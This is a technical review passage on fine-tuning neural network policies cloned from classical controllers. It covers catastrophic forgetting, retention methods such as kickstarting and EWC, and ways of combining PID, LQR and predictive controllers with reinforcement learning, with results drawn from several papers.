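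Part of the gap may arise because Wołczyk and colleagues switched off PPO's bonus for random actions in the runs with a retention method. Tests on saved games give more direct evidence of forgetting. AutoAscend played until it first reached level 4, and the networks took over from there, so the tests measured how well they played on that level whether or not they could reach it unaided. Cloning on old states and kickstarting both consistently improved play on level 4, while EWC helped only for a time.

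A second set of saved games began at Sokoban, a puzzle level that brings no immediate reward but unlocks useful equipment. With plain fine-tuning, the policy lost the ability to solve it. Kickstarting had the highest score but also retained this skill poorly, because early in fine-tuning the policy never reached Sokoban and so never practiced it. Cloning on old states retained the skill because AutoAscend's games included the puzzle.

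### A robot task with continuous actions

Wołczyk and colleagues built a task to study the state coverage gap. A simulated arm has to complete four stages in one episode: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall. They trained a policy with SAC on the last two stages until it always succeeded, then fine-tuned it on the whole sequence.

Plain fine-tuning did no better than training from random weights. The arm lost both familiar skills while learning to hammer and push, and relearned them slowly once it reached the stages that needed them. With cloning on old states, it completed all four stages 80 percent of the time. Episodic memory came second and EWC third.

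Each stage had its own output layer, so the interference must have come through the hidden layers that all stages shared. Partial forgetting was enough to make the policy fail. After 100,000 steps, the network still gave high probability to the correct actions in some states of the last stage, but its success rate there had already dropped to zero.

Changing the order of the stages provides the clearest evidence for the near-and-far explanation. Plain fine-tuning did not forget the familiar stages when they came first, and it performed about as well as the retention methods. It did worse as more unfamiliar stages were placed before them. Wołczyk and colleagues measured the benefit of pre-training on a scale where 0 means learning no faster than from random weights and 1 means perfect success from the first step. On the last stage, plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 after one unfamiliar stage and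 0 after four, while cloning on old states scored 0.93 and 0.97 in the same two cases.

Cloning on old states normally used 10,000 stored samples. The policy still made progress with only 100, though its performance dropped more at the start. A controller's recordings usually contain far more than that, so an engineer will probably have enough samples.

The states do not have to differ much for the policy to forget. In another version of the task, the unfamiliar stages were copies of the familiar ones with every observation shifted by a constant. The policy kept all of its skill with a shift of 0.01, lost part of it with 0.1, and lost all of it with 1.

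A similar pattern appeared in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which has discrete actions. Wołczyk and colleagues pre-trained a policy on the rooms from Room 7 onward, then fine-tuned it from the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. The rate began to recover after 20 million steps, when the policy reached that room again, but never returned to its original level. Cloning on old states and EWC kept the success rate stable.

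### Why kickstarting wins in NetHack and fails on the robot

Kickstarting relies on the old policy being a useful guide in the states the learner visits. In NetHack, the clone had trained on complete games, so its actions were reasonable almost everywhere the learner went. As the learner got deeper into the dungeon, kickstarting preserved the clone's skills there too.

The robot's old policy had never trained on hammering or on the first pushing stage, so its actions there were arbitrary. Kickstarting penalized the learner for departing from those actions, which prevented it from learning those stages. Kickstarting failed completely in this task and in Montezuma's Revenge. Cloning the old policy on the states it was trained on corrects the learner only in the far states, so the learner is still free to change its behavior in the near ones.

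The size of kickstarting's lead over cloning in NetHack is less certain because kickstarting's penalty decayed exponentially during training, while cloning's stayed constant. The decay also left the policy freer to improve. Wołczyk and colleagues note that any retention method can limit a policy's improvement if the pre-trained policy was poor.

For a cloned controller, the choice between kickstarting and continued cloning depends on what the recordings contain. If they cover whole runs, the clone has an imperfect cloning gap, and kickstarting is a reasonable first choice. If they cover only steady operation but fine-tuning has to include start-up, there is a state coverage gap, and the engineer should keep cloning on the recorded states.

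### Cloning that causes forgetting

Islam and colleagues, whose work was mentioned in connection with PORL, found that continued cloning can itself erase a policy's skills. They pre-trained policies on recordings for a million updates, deleted the recordings, and then fine-tuned the policies for a million steps on 35 simulated robot tasks.

The main tests used flow policies, which generate actions from random noise. In one method, IFQL, the flow policy generates 32 or 64 candidate actions and the critic picks the best one, a technique called best-of-N. Fine-tuning normally keeps updating the flow policy with a cloning loss, but once the recordings are gone, that loss trains it to copy the learner's own recent actions.

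The flow policy's error on held-out recordings rose sharply within the first 100,000 steps. As the policy's actions became less varied, the robots repeated the same few movements, and the critic became worse at distinguishing states in successful trajectories from states in poor ones.

Freezing the flow policy prevented this, because the critic could keep getting better at choosing among the policy's proposals. The table shows final success rates on two tasks by when cloning stopped.

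| Cloning stopped after | Arranging two cubes | Four-legged robot dribbling a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Each result comes from only three runs per task, so the differences among the middle rows may be due to chance. The advantage of freezing at once is much larger than those differences.

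Islam and colleagues also ruled out several simpler explanations. Making the cloning loss ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse, and neither did resetting the optimizer. A warm-up of 25,000 steps with the pre-trained policy prevented total failure, but freezing worked much better. The same collapse occurred with recordings of six human operators controlling a simulated arm.

### Whether the two findings conflict

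Wołczyk and colleagues' recommendation to keep cloning during fine-tuning is compatible with Islam and colleagues' recommendation to stop, because the two cloning losses use different data.

| Method | States | Actions to match |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning on old states | from pre-training | the pre-trained policy's |
| Kickstarting | visited now | the pre-trained policy's |
| Continued cloning without the recordings | visited now | the learner's own recent ones |

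Cloning on old states and kickstarting both train the learner to match a fixed policy. Continued cloning without the recordings uses only the learner's own actions as targets. If the learner happens to repeat one action for a while, the loss makes that action more likely, and nothing moves the policy back toward its earlier behavior.

One of the methods that Islam and colleagues tested even includes a form of kickstarting. In FQL, a fast network μ_ψ controls the robot and trains on

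$$L(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{s,z}\Big[-Q\big(s,\mu_\psi(s,z)\big)+\alpha\,\big\|\mu_\psi(s,z)-F_*(s,z)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where z is random noise and F_* is the frozen flow policy. The second term keeps the network close to the pre-trained policy in states from the learner's own experience. On the cube task, FQL succeeded 97.7 percent of the time with this term. It never succeeded when Islam and colleagues removed the term, or when they kept the term but let the flow policy go on cloning recent experience.

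Stopping the cloning loss is also not enough to prevent collapse if the policy itself keeps changing. Islam and colleagues tested ReBRAC, whose policy has no frozen part, and it collapsed with or without the loss. Wołczyk and colleagues' results would lead us to expect this from plain fine-tuning.

The two papers' remedies differ in how widely they apply. A critic that only chooses among a frozen policy's proposals has the same limit as best-of-N, which would be serious in the four-stage task, where the pre-trained policy had never learned to hammer. Freezing also failed when Islam and colleagues replaced the flow policy with a normal distribution, which suggests the proposals need to be varied. A flow policy cloned from a single deterministic controller would propose almost the same action every time, so freezing it would leave the critic little to choose from. An engineer who still has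 the controller's recordings would probably do better to keep using them.

### Whether to hold on to the policy or the data

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose preserving either the pre-trained policy or the recorded episodes, whichever has the higher average return. A warm-up like WSRL's can preserve the policy, while mixing the recordings into each training batch preserves the data.

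They tested the rule on 21 datasets with three pre-training methods, one of which was behavior cloning. It predicted the better approach in 45 of the 63 settings and the opposite in three. Keeping the recordings improved results in 19 of the 23 settings where they were better than the policy. In 13 of those 23, even resetting the network to random weights and learning only from the recordings and new experience helped, so a poor clone can be less useful than the data it was trained on.

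A clone seldom outperforms the controller it copied, so this rule usually favors keeping the controller's recordings. If the clone performs about as well as the controller, either approach should work. NetHack does not fit the rule neatly. AutoAscend played better than its clone, yet kickstarting from the clone worked better than cloning on states from AutoAscend's games. Average return does not measure which states a dataset covers, and Li and colleagues suggest coverage as the next factor to study.

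### Large robot models forget less

Recent work on large vision-and-language models that control robots suggests that forgetting is not inevitable. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained such models on one simulated task after another without giving them access to earlier tasks. In the main experiment, the success rate on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average.

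In Hu and colleagues' experiments, this stability depended on three conditions: reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, a model with 7 billion weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. With supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning, success on earlier tasks fell by 78.7 points. Without LoRA, it fell by 40.9 points. With a network of 12 million weights, average success dropped from about 67 percent before training to 13 percent after.

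To see why size matters, they measured how much an update for a new task disturbs the old ones. Let g_i be the gradient of the new task's loss for weight i, and f_i the importance of that weight for the pre-training tasks, taken from the same Fisher matrix that EWC uses and scaled to a maximum of 1. The measure is

$$E_F=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

It averaged 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one, so updates to the large model mostly changed weights that mattered little to its old skills. But size alone may not be enough to prevent forgetting, since Wołczyk and colleagues varied the width and depth of their much smaller robot networks and found no clear relation between size and forgetting.

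*RL's Razor* (2025) offers an explanation for why reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised learning. In tests on language models and a simulated robot, forgetting depended on how far the new policy had moved from the original on the new task, measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning tends to move the policy less because it adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy already takes.

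Retention methods can hurt performance more than they help when there is little to forget. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, EWC reduced final success from 81.2 to 66.1 percent because it restricted learning, and replaying expert demonstrations of earlier tasks did not help. When replay is needed, a small amount may be enough. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that replaying about 2 percent of the old data was especially effective in large pre-trained models.

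Large models can still forget, and the type of reinforcement learning also affects how much. *ACCRUE* (2026) fine-tuned large robot models on a series of tasks with a method that, like SAC, learns from stored experience. Ordinary experience replay ended with a forgetting score of 0.529 and a success rate of 61 percent, while ACCRUE's own method ended with 0.037 and 96 percent.

Staying close to a cloned policy can also speed up learning. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) trained a large model to control a simulated arm, using demonstrations from a motion planner. They compared plain PPO with two versions that added a penalty, either for differing from a cloned policy (kickstarting) or for differing from the demonstrations (cloning). The penalty's weight stayed constant for 100,000 steps and then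 faded to zero by step 300,000.

After a million steps, plain PPO succeeded in 75 percent of trials under the training conditions and 64 percent under altered ones. Starting PPO from the clone without any penalty gave 87 and 69 percent, compared with 93 and 77 percent with kickstarting and 91 and 74 percent with cloning on the demonstrations. Plain PPO needed twice as many steps to match kickstarting. Temporary guidance helped, but the versions with a penalty started from a less thoroughly cloned model, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of guidance on forgetting. Each result also comes from at most two training runs.

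A network that copies a PID or predictive controller is usually far smaller than these large models, and engineers usually fine-tune all of its weights. It therefore resembles the small networks that forgot, so the results from large models don't justify leaving out methods for retaining skills. Engineers can check for forgetting throughout fine-tuning by starting test episodes in the later phases of the process, as Wołczyk and colleagues did with saved games. The cloning loss on the old recordings is a less reliable sign, because it also rises when the policy improves on the controller.

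## Using the controller's rule instead of its recordings

A controller is a rule that can usually give an action in any state, including states missing from its recordings. In the scalar example, the recordings stop at 0.1, but the formula u = −0.9x still gives the right action at x = 0.5, which is −0.45. A human demonstrator could not provide actions for millions of such states, but a PID or LQR controller can do so with very little computation. A predictive controller can too, though it must solve an optimization problem for each state. Poor state coverage is therefore partly a choice when the expert is a controller.

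Engineers can use the rule to compute the controller's actions in more states and train the policy on them, write the rule directly into the network's weights, or leave the controller running and train a network to adjust its actions.

### Querying the controller where the learner goes

DAgger runs the learner's own policy to find the states to ask the controller about, which is risky on real equipment while that policy is poor. Guided policy search, which Levine and Koltun introduced in 2013, instead trains the network on trajectories that an optimizer computes. *Sample-Efficient Policy Learning based on Completely Behavior Cloning* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version in which simple linear controllers run the system during training, so a half-trained network never does. These controllers rely on a learned model and can fail badly if it is inaccurate. Another version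 uses a predictive controller, which reduces the damage from model errors by replanning at every step.

Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2020), in *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas*, use a teacher that deliberately moves toward the learner's behavior. An artificial pancreas gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, based on readings from a glucose sensor. In each round of training, the method

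1. runs an adaptive teacher on a simulated patient for one day;
2. asks the original predictive controller what it would do in each state that comes up;
3. adds these answers to the dataset and trains the network on all of it.

The adaptive teacher is a predictive controller with an extra term in its cost. In round i it minimizes

$$J(x,u)+\rho_i\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|u-u_{\text{learner}}\big\|,\qquad \rho_i=1-0.8^{\,i-1}$$

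where J is the usual cost of poor glucose control and the expectation is over the learner's random actions. The weight ρ is zero in the first round, 0.2 in the second and 0.87 in the tenth. The teacher thus visits states more and more like the learner's, but J still discourages it from letting glucose go out of range.

After 20 rounds, the learned policy kept glucose in the safe range 79.6 percent of the time. A policy trained on the same number of examples from the original controller's trajectories did so only 17.4 percent of the time. The original controller kept glucose in range more than 99 percent of the time, so its trajectories probably contained few examples of how to bring glucose back.

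The final policy also outperformed the predictive controller that a real device could use, which has to estimate the patient's internal state from noisy sensor readings. The policy kept glucose in range 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.4 percent for that controller. Chen and colleagues trained the policy to choose the same doses as a controller that was given the true state, which a simulator can provide. That controller reached 99.8 percent, while the policy used only sensor readings, past doses and meal data. The policy took about 20 milliseconds per decision, more than 150 times faster than the predictive controller. All the patients were simulated, and every method was given information about future meals.

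### Starting new optimal paths partway through

Some experts compute an entire optimal path from a given starting state. Each query is expensive, but it provides the right action at every point along the path. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design*, use this to train a network that lands a simulated quadrotor in 16 seconds. The quadrotor has 12 state variables. The method works as follows:

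1. Compute optimal paths from 500 starting states and train a network on them.
2. Run the network from the same starting states, but stop after 10 seconds.
3. Compute new optimal paths from the states it has reached, and replace all the data after that time with them.
4. Train a new network, run it for 14 seconds and repeat.

A path that begins at 10 seconds supplies 31 training examples, one every 0.2 seconds. Stopping early also avoids running a poor policy for long.

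Success is measured by the cost ratio, which is the network's total cost divided by the optimal cost from the same start. The ratio averaged 16.43 after the first round of training, 3.69 after the second and 1.17 after the third. On one test flight, where the optimum was 6.3, the cost fell from 3,296 to 120 and then to 6.7. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks lowered the mean ratio to 1.03. Training on all 1,500 paths from ordinary starting states gave a ratio of 2.15, so more data of the original kind helped, but much less.

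With 500 starting states, DAgger did about as well as progressive sampling, with a ratio of 1.19. With 300, its ratio rose to 1.50, compared with 1.34 for progressive sampling. Zhang and colleagues explain that DAgger needs a good first policy because it collects states from the whole flight at once.

They also prove an advantage for a one-dimensional problem in which the action sets the speed, so that dx/dt = u. The cost is the average of u² plus the squared final distance from zero. Suppose the solver's action on each path is off by a random constant with mean mε and variance σ²ε², and the policy already has the correct feedback gain but must learn an offset. With NT paths in total for an episode of duration T, the expected extra costs are

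$$\begin{aligned}\text{cloning:}\quad&(T^2+1)\Big(m^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{NT}\Big)\varepsilon^2\\ \text{DAgger:}\quad&\ge\Big(\frac{T^2m^2}{4}+\frac{T\sigma^2}{3N}\Big)\varepsilon^2\\ \text{progressive sampling:}\quad&\le 3\Big(m^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big)\varepsilon^2\end{aligned}$$

For T = N = 100, m = 0.1 and σ = 1, these are about 101ε², at least 25ε² and at most 0.06ε². The recorded paths all tend to drift in the same direction, and a clone reproduces the drift. New paths that start from drifted states include the actions that correct the drift. The gap is this large because the solver's error is systematic, and it would be smaller for a solver whose errors average out.

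### Querying first, then optimizing the cost

Even when the controller supplies actions for the states the policy meets, the network learns only to match those actions. *Offline Supervised Learning V.S. Online Direct Policy Optimization* (Zhao and Han, 2022) compares this kind of training with direct policy optimization, which minimizes the cost itself. Direct optimization simulates the system with known equations and calculates how a small change in each network weight would affect the total cost. It needs no demonstrations or critic, but it needs an exact, differentiable model of the system.

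In a task where a satellite had to stop rotating, training on optimal paths gave a cost ratio of 1.003 after two minutes of computing, including data generation. Direct optimization from random weights took 87 minutes to reach 1.048. The problem had only six state variables and smooth behavior, so the demonstrations were good enough to make fine-tuning unnecessary.

The quadrotor landing was harder, and direct optimization still had an average cost ratio of 9.72 after 426 minutes. Zhao and Han then trained networks on two datasets of the same size, one with paths from uniformly chosen starting states and the other built by adaptive sampling like the method above. They fine-tuned the networks by direct optimization. The table gives average cost ratios.

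| Training data | No fine-tuning | 100 iterations | 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform starting states | 6.45 | 3.07 | 1.55 |
| Adaptive sampling | 2.05 | 1.26 | 1.06 |

Adaptive sampling gave fine-tuning a much better starting point, and fine-tuning corrected much of the damage from poorly chosen data. Generating the adaptive dataset and training on it took 225 minutes, compared with 68 without adaptive sampling, but 100 iterations of fine-tuning then took only nine minutes.

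The validation loss was about 0.0001 for both datasets, although their costs differed threefold. When Zhao and Han continued supervised training on the uniform data, the cost barely improved. Fine-tuning reduced the cost quickly while slightly increasing the supervised loss.

These results are encouraging for pre-training on a controller's answers, but they may not carry over to PPO or SAC. Direct optimization calculates the effect of each weight from the equations, whereas reinforcement learning estimates it from noisy trials. Zhao and Han also tried PPO without giving it the equations, and it did considerably worse than direct optimization from random weights.

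### Writing the controller into the network

Some rules are simple enough to copy without training. An LQR controller is a single linear layer with weights −K. A PID controller is also a linear layer if its inputs include the present error, the accumulated error and the previous error. Engineers can set these weights by hand, which makes the copy exact in every state.

A predictive controller with a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear limits also has an exact formula, though a longer one. Suppose a controller for the scalar system x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t looks one step ahead and minimizes

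$$3x_{t+1}^2+u_t^2\qquad\text{subject to } |u_t|\le 0.45$$

Without the limit, the best action is −0.9x, the rule from the earlier examples. With it, the solution is

$$u(x)=\begin{cases}0.45 & x<-0.5\\-0.9x & -0.5\le x\le 0.5\\-0.45 & x>0.5\end{cases}$$

The same pattern holds with more state variables and longer plans. The state space divides into flat-sided regions according to which limits are active. In region r, the action is a linear function of the state plus a constant, F_r x + g_r. Multi-parametric programming computes all the regions and their formulas in advance.

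Zou and colleagues write this solution into a network in three steps:

1. Each unit in the first layer checks one inequality, such as x ≤ 0.5, and outputs 1 if it holds.
2. Each unit in the second layer corresponds to one region and outputs 1 if all the inequalities for that region hold.
3. The formula for the selected region then gives the action.

At x = 0.5 this network outputs −0.45, while the nearest-neighbor clone outputs −0.09. The method uses no demonstrations, so it covers every state for which the controller defines an action.

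The network grows with the number of regions. If only the actions have limits, each of m actions at each of N planned steps can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so there can be up to 3^{mN} regions. For the three-step plans that Zou and colleagues used, the maximum is 27 regions with one action and 531,441 with four. Many of these combinations never occur, but limits on the states add more. The method also needs the full state and a linear model, or a piecewise linear approximation of a nonlinear one.

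Zou and colleagues fine-tuned such networks with DDPG, an actor-critic method that preceded TD3, on a pendulum, a simulated quadcopter and a small traffic network. The networks performed well from the start and improved slightly. On the pendulum and quadcopter, they also pre-trained ordinary networks on the controller's recordings, but these learned little faster than networks with random weights, which they attribute to states missing from the recordings. Their comparison also changes the network design and adds a penalty for large policy updates, so it does not isolate the effect of the missing states.

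The design may also reduce forgetting. Each region has its own weights, and fine-tuning leaves the boundaries fixed, so an update from one region cannot directly change the policy's actions in another. But the regions share a critic, which starts with random weights and can give bad value estimates. An exact copy of the controller avoids cloning errors but still needs protection from these estimates. Zou and colleagues also warn that learning from random actions can make a good initial policy worse.

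### Learning a correction around a running controller

An engineer can also leave the controller in place and train a network only to correct it:

$$u_t=\pi_E(x_t)+f_\theta(x_t)$$

If the weights in the last layer of f_θ start at zero, the correction is zero in every state, and the system initially behaves exactly as it did without it. The controller can be any program that returns an action, because the policy gradient with respect to θ does not pass through it.

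This also makes exploration easier. In the scalar example, the correction f_θ is added to a stable system, giving x_{t+1} = 0.3x_t + f_θ(x_t), instead of to the original unstable one. If the correction's magnitude never exceeds α, the deviation shrinks until it is at most about α/0.7, or 0.14 for α = 0.1, whatever the network outputs. Without a limit on the correction, there is no such guarantee. For example, f_θ(x) = 0.8x would make the state grow by 10 percent per step.

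*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) used a simulated robot arm to test corrections to controllers with various flaws. The arm received a reward only when an object was at its target. The table gives approximate success rates in percent.

| Task | Flaw in the controller | Controller alone | With correction | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | plans too coarsely | 50 | 100 | 100 |
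| Push a slippery block | expects five times the friction | 45 | 100 | 100 |
| Pick up and place a block | gains too high | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Pull a block with a hook | expects exact positions, but sensors are noisy | 15 | 80 | failed |
| Pull varied objects with a hook | expects a cube and a smooth table | 55 | just under 80 | failed |

On the pick-and-place task, learning with a correction took about a tenth as many steps as learning from scratch. Performance still dropped early on because the critic started untrained.

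The noisy hook task is the most informative because the controller succeeded only 15 percent of the time. Silver and colleagues also tried using the controller only to choose some exploratory actions, but this did poorly. They suggest that the controller makes the remaining problem easier to learn, even when it rarely solves the task by itself.

In another test, Silver and colleagues started from a policy similar to the nearest-neighbor clone in the scalar example. They stored the actions of a slow predictive controller in 500 states, and the policy repeated the action from the closest stored state. With a learned correction, this crude copy performed better than the controller. A correction can therefore make up for some gaps in coverage, provided that fine-tuning visits the states where those gaps matter.

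### How much freedom the correction needs

Unlimited corrections can cause trouble on tasks that need precision. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) adds corrections to cloned policies for robot arms and hands. It freezes the clone and limits each component of the correction to between −α and α. It applies the correction on a small share of steps at first, then steadily raises that share to 100 percent.

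The method brought two kinds of clone close to perfect success on the tasks tested with direct state measurements. Corrections without these restrictions improved a diffusion policy on only three of six tasks and did poorly with the other kind of clone. Final success rates were similar for limits between 0.1 and 0.5 on one task, and for limits between 0.03 and 0.1 on a task that required precise stacking. Too small a limit could reduce the final policy's performance, and too large a limit slowed learning. Introducing the correction too quickly could make training fail completely.

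Freezing the clone prevents it from forgetting but also preserves its errors in undemonstrated states. Suppose a correction limited to 0.1 is added to the nearest-neighbor clone in the scalar example. Beyond x = 0.95, no correction can bring the state back, because the clone and the correction together supply at most −0.19. With the original controller and the same limit, the state always returns. An engineer who still has a fast controller would therefore do better to correct the controller than a clone of it.

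Daoudi, Mavkov and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Improving a Proportional Integral Controller with Reinforcement Learning on a Throttle Valve Benchmark*, using three physical valves that control the air supply of car engines. Friction made the proportional-integral controller overshoot and oscillate around its target. They added a learned correction with half the range of the full control input and trained it with TD3 for 2,500 five-second episodes, or about three hours.

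The combination learned faster than TD3 alone, and both eventually tracked the target much better than the original controller. But when Daoudi and colleagues added strong noise to the measurements or the control signal, TD3 alone had a lower error than the combination in some cases. The controller's formula multiplies an error in the latest measurement by as much as 2.3, which probably produces swings too large for the limited correction to cancel.

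### Adjusting the gains or the controller's share

A network can also set the controller's gains instead of adding to its output. In control-informed reinforcement learning, Bloor and colleagues train a network that takes recent measurements and targets as input and outputs the three PID gains for each control loop at every step. The PID formula then computes the action, so the controller responds to the error even before the network is trained.

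Bloor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor. Training took about ten minutes and used a search over many candidate networks instead of policy gradients. On a test with one target outside the training range, the total reward was −1.33 with learned gains, −1.77 with fixed gains and −2.08 for a network that chose the actions directly. They describe the advantage over fixed gains as marginal.

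Training must still cover the conditions that require different gains. At high product concentrations, further heating destroys more product than it creates, so the controller needs a much smaller gain or one with the opposite sign. The fixed controller and the network trained at lower concentrations both became unstable at these concentrations, with rewards of −6.81 and −4.04 respectively. Including the highest concentrations in training raised the network's reward to −2.07 and stabilized the reactor.

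Another possibility is to give the controller more control in some states than in others. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Control Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, combine a predictive controller with a SAC policy:

$$u=\beta(x)\,\pi_E(x)+\big(1-\beta(x)\big)\,\pi_\theta(x)$$

A separate network sets β(x). Tian and colleagues pre-train it to give values close to 1 everywhere, so the system initially follows the predictive controller. Training then adjusts β to raise the critic's estimate of future reward. The learned policy takes over where it appears better, and β should stay close to 1 in states the system has not yet visited.

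They prove that if reinforcement learning finds the single best policy, β falls to zero and the controller no longer limits performance. They also report that the method stayed safe during training on simulated glucose control, a chemical reactor and a pole balanced on a cart, and performed about as well as methods that ignore safety. In these tests, the predictive controller's model used different parameters from those of the real system.

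The weak point is that β also comes from a neural network, so lowering β in familiar states may lower it in unfamiliar ones too, for the same reason that fine-tuning causes forgetting. In the scalar example, if the learned policy does nothing in a new state, the controller's share must be at least 22 percent to keep the state from growing. Averaging can also turn two good actions into a bad one, for example if one would steer left around an obstacle and the other right. Choosing one of the two proposed actions, as Q2RL does, avoids this.

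Jump-start training divides each episode by time instead. The existing controller runs the first part and the learner runs the rest. As the learner improves, the handover comes earlier, until the learner runs the whole episode. The learner practices the final part of the task first, which is the reverse of the order that led to forgetting in the four-stage robot task. Yuan and colleagues found jump-start training the best of the alternatives they compared with Policy Decorator, but it outperformed the original clone in only about half of the cases. It also did not preserve the clone's smooth movements, since it trains an entirely new policy.

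### When the controller is wrong or has no answer

Better coverage of a rule helps only where the rule is good. The limited controller from the piecewise example cannot apply an action below −0.45, so the deviation grows from any state above 2.25, whatever the controller or an exact copy of it does. If the controller must also keep the next state within 1 of zero, its optimization problem has no solution beyond x = 1.21, so neither querying the controller nor copying it exactly gives an action there. The engineer must then provide a fallback, for example by allowing small violations of the limit but penalizing them heavily.

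Errors in the model are harder to notice, because the controller still outputs an action. Suppose the deviation in the scalar system actually doubles at each step without control, instead of growing by 20 percent. Under the rule u = −0.9x, it then still grows by 10 percent per step. Querying the rule in every state would reproduce this failure exactly. A learned correction of −0.2x would fix it, but if the correction were limited to 0.1, it could stop the growth only when x is within 1 of zero.

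Zou and colleagues tested an exact copy under this kind of error by reducing the quadcopter's mass. The predictive controller handled a 10 percent error but could not recover from its mistakes at 40 percent. The copy also started badly, but reinforcement learning improved it. An exact copy can therefore be a useful starting point for fine-tuning even when the rule is poor, as long as the first trials are run in a simulator.

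Averaging the solver's answers can also give a bad action, even when each answer is good. If a pendulum can swing up equally well to the left or the right, the solver may return different directions for nearby states, and a network trained with squared error may learn an action in between. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that each state has only one optimal path. They also exclude rules that switch abruptly between extreme actions, which ordinary networks may not represent well.

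### Choosing between the methods

In their survey, Reiter and colleagues write that predictive control suits systems with little data but a good model, while reinforcement learning suits those with large amounts of data. They add that a predictive controller can guarantee that the system stays within its limits, but only with respect to a particular model. The methods in this section combine the two approaches in different proportions.

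| Method | Model needed for training | Controller still runs afterward | What acts during training | What limits the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive teacher | yes | no | a modified predictive controller | the controller with full information |
| Progressive sampling | yes | no | the learner, in simulation | the solver's paths, unless fine-tuning follows |
| Exact copy | yes, linear or piecewise linear | no | the copy plus exploration noise | the form of the rule in each region |
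| Bounded correction | only if the controller uses one | yes | the controller plus a correction | the size of the correction |
| Learned PID gains | a simulator, in the tests so far | yes | a PID controller with changing gains | what a PID formula can do |
| State-dependent mixing | yes, for the predictive controller | until its share reaches zero | a weighted mix | how well the learner and β train |
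| Jump-start training | only if the controller uses one | no | the controller, then the learner | how well the learner explores |

Whether to clone a controller or keep it often depends on how long it takes to run. If a predictive controller is too slow for the hardware, adding a learned correction to its output does not help, because the controller still has to run at every step. It makes sense instead to query the controller across a wide range of states in a simulator, train a fast network on its outputs, and then learn a bounded correction to that network. A PID or LQR controller takes almost no time to run, so there is little reason to clone it. The engineer can keep it and use reinforcement learning only for the correction, with a limit large enough to cover the controller's known faults.
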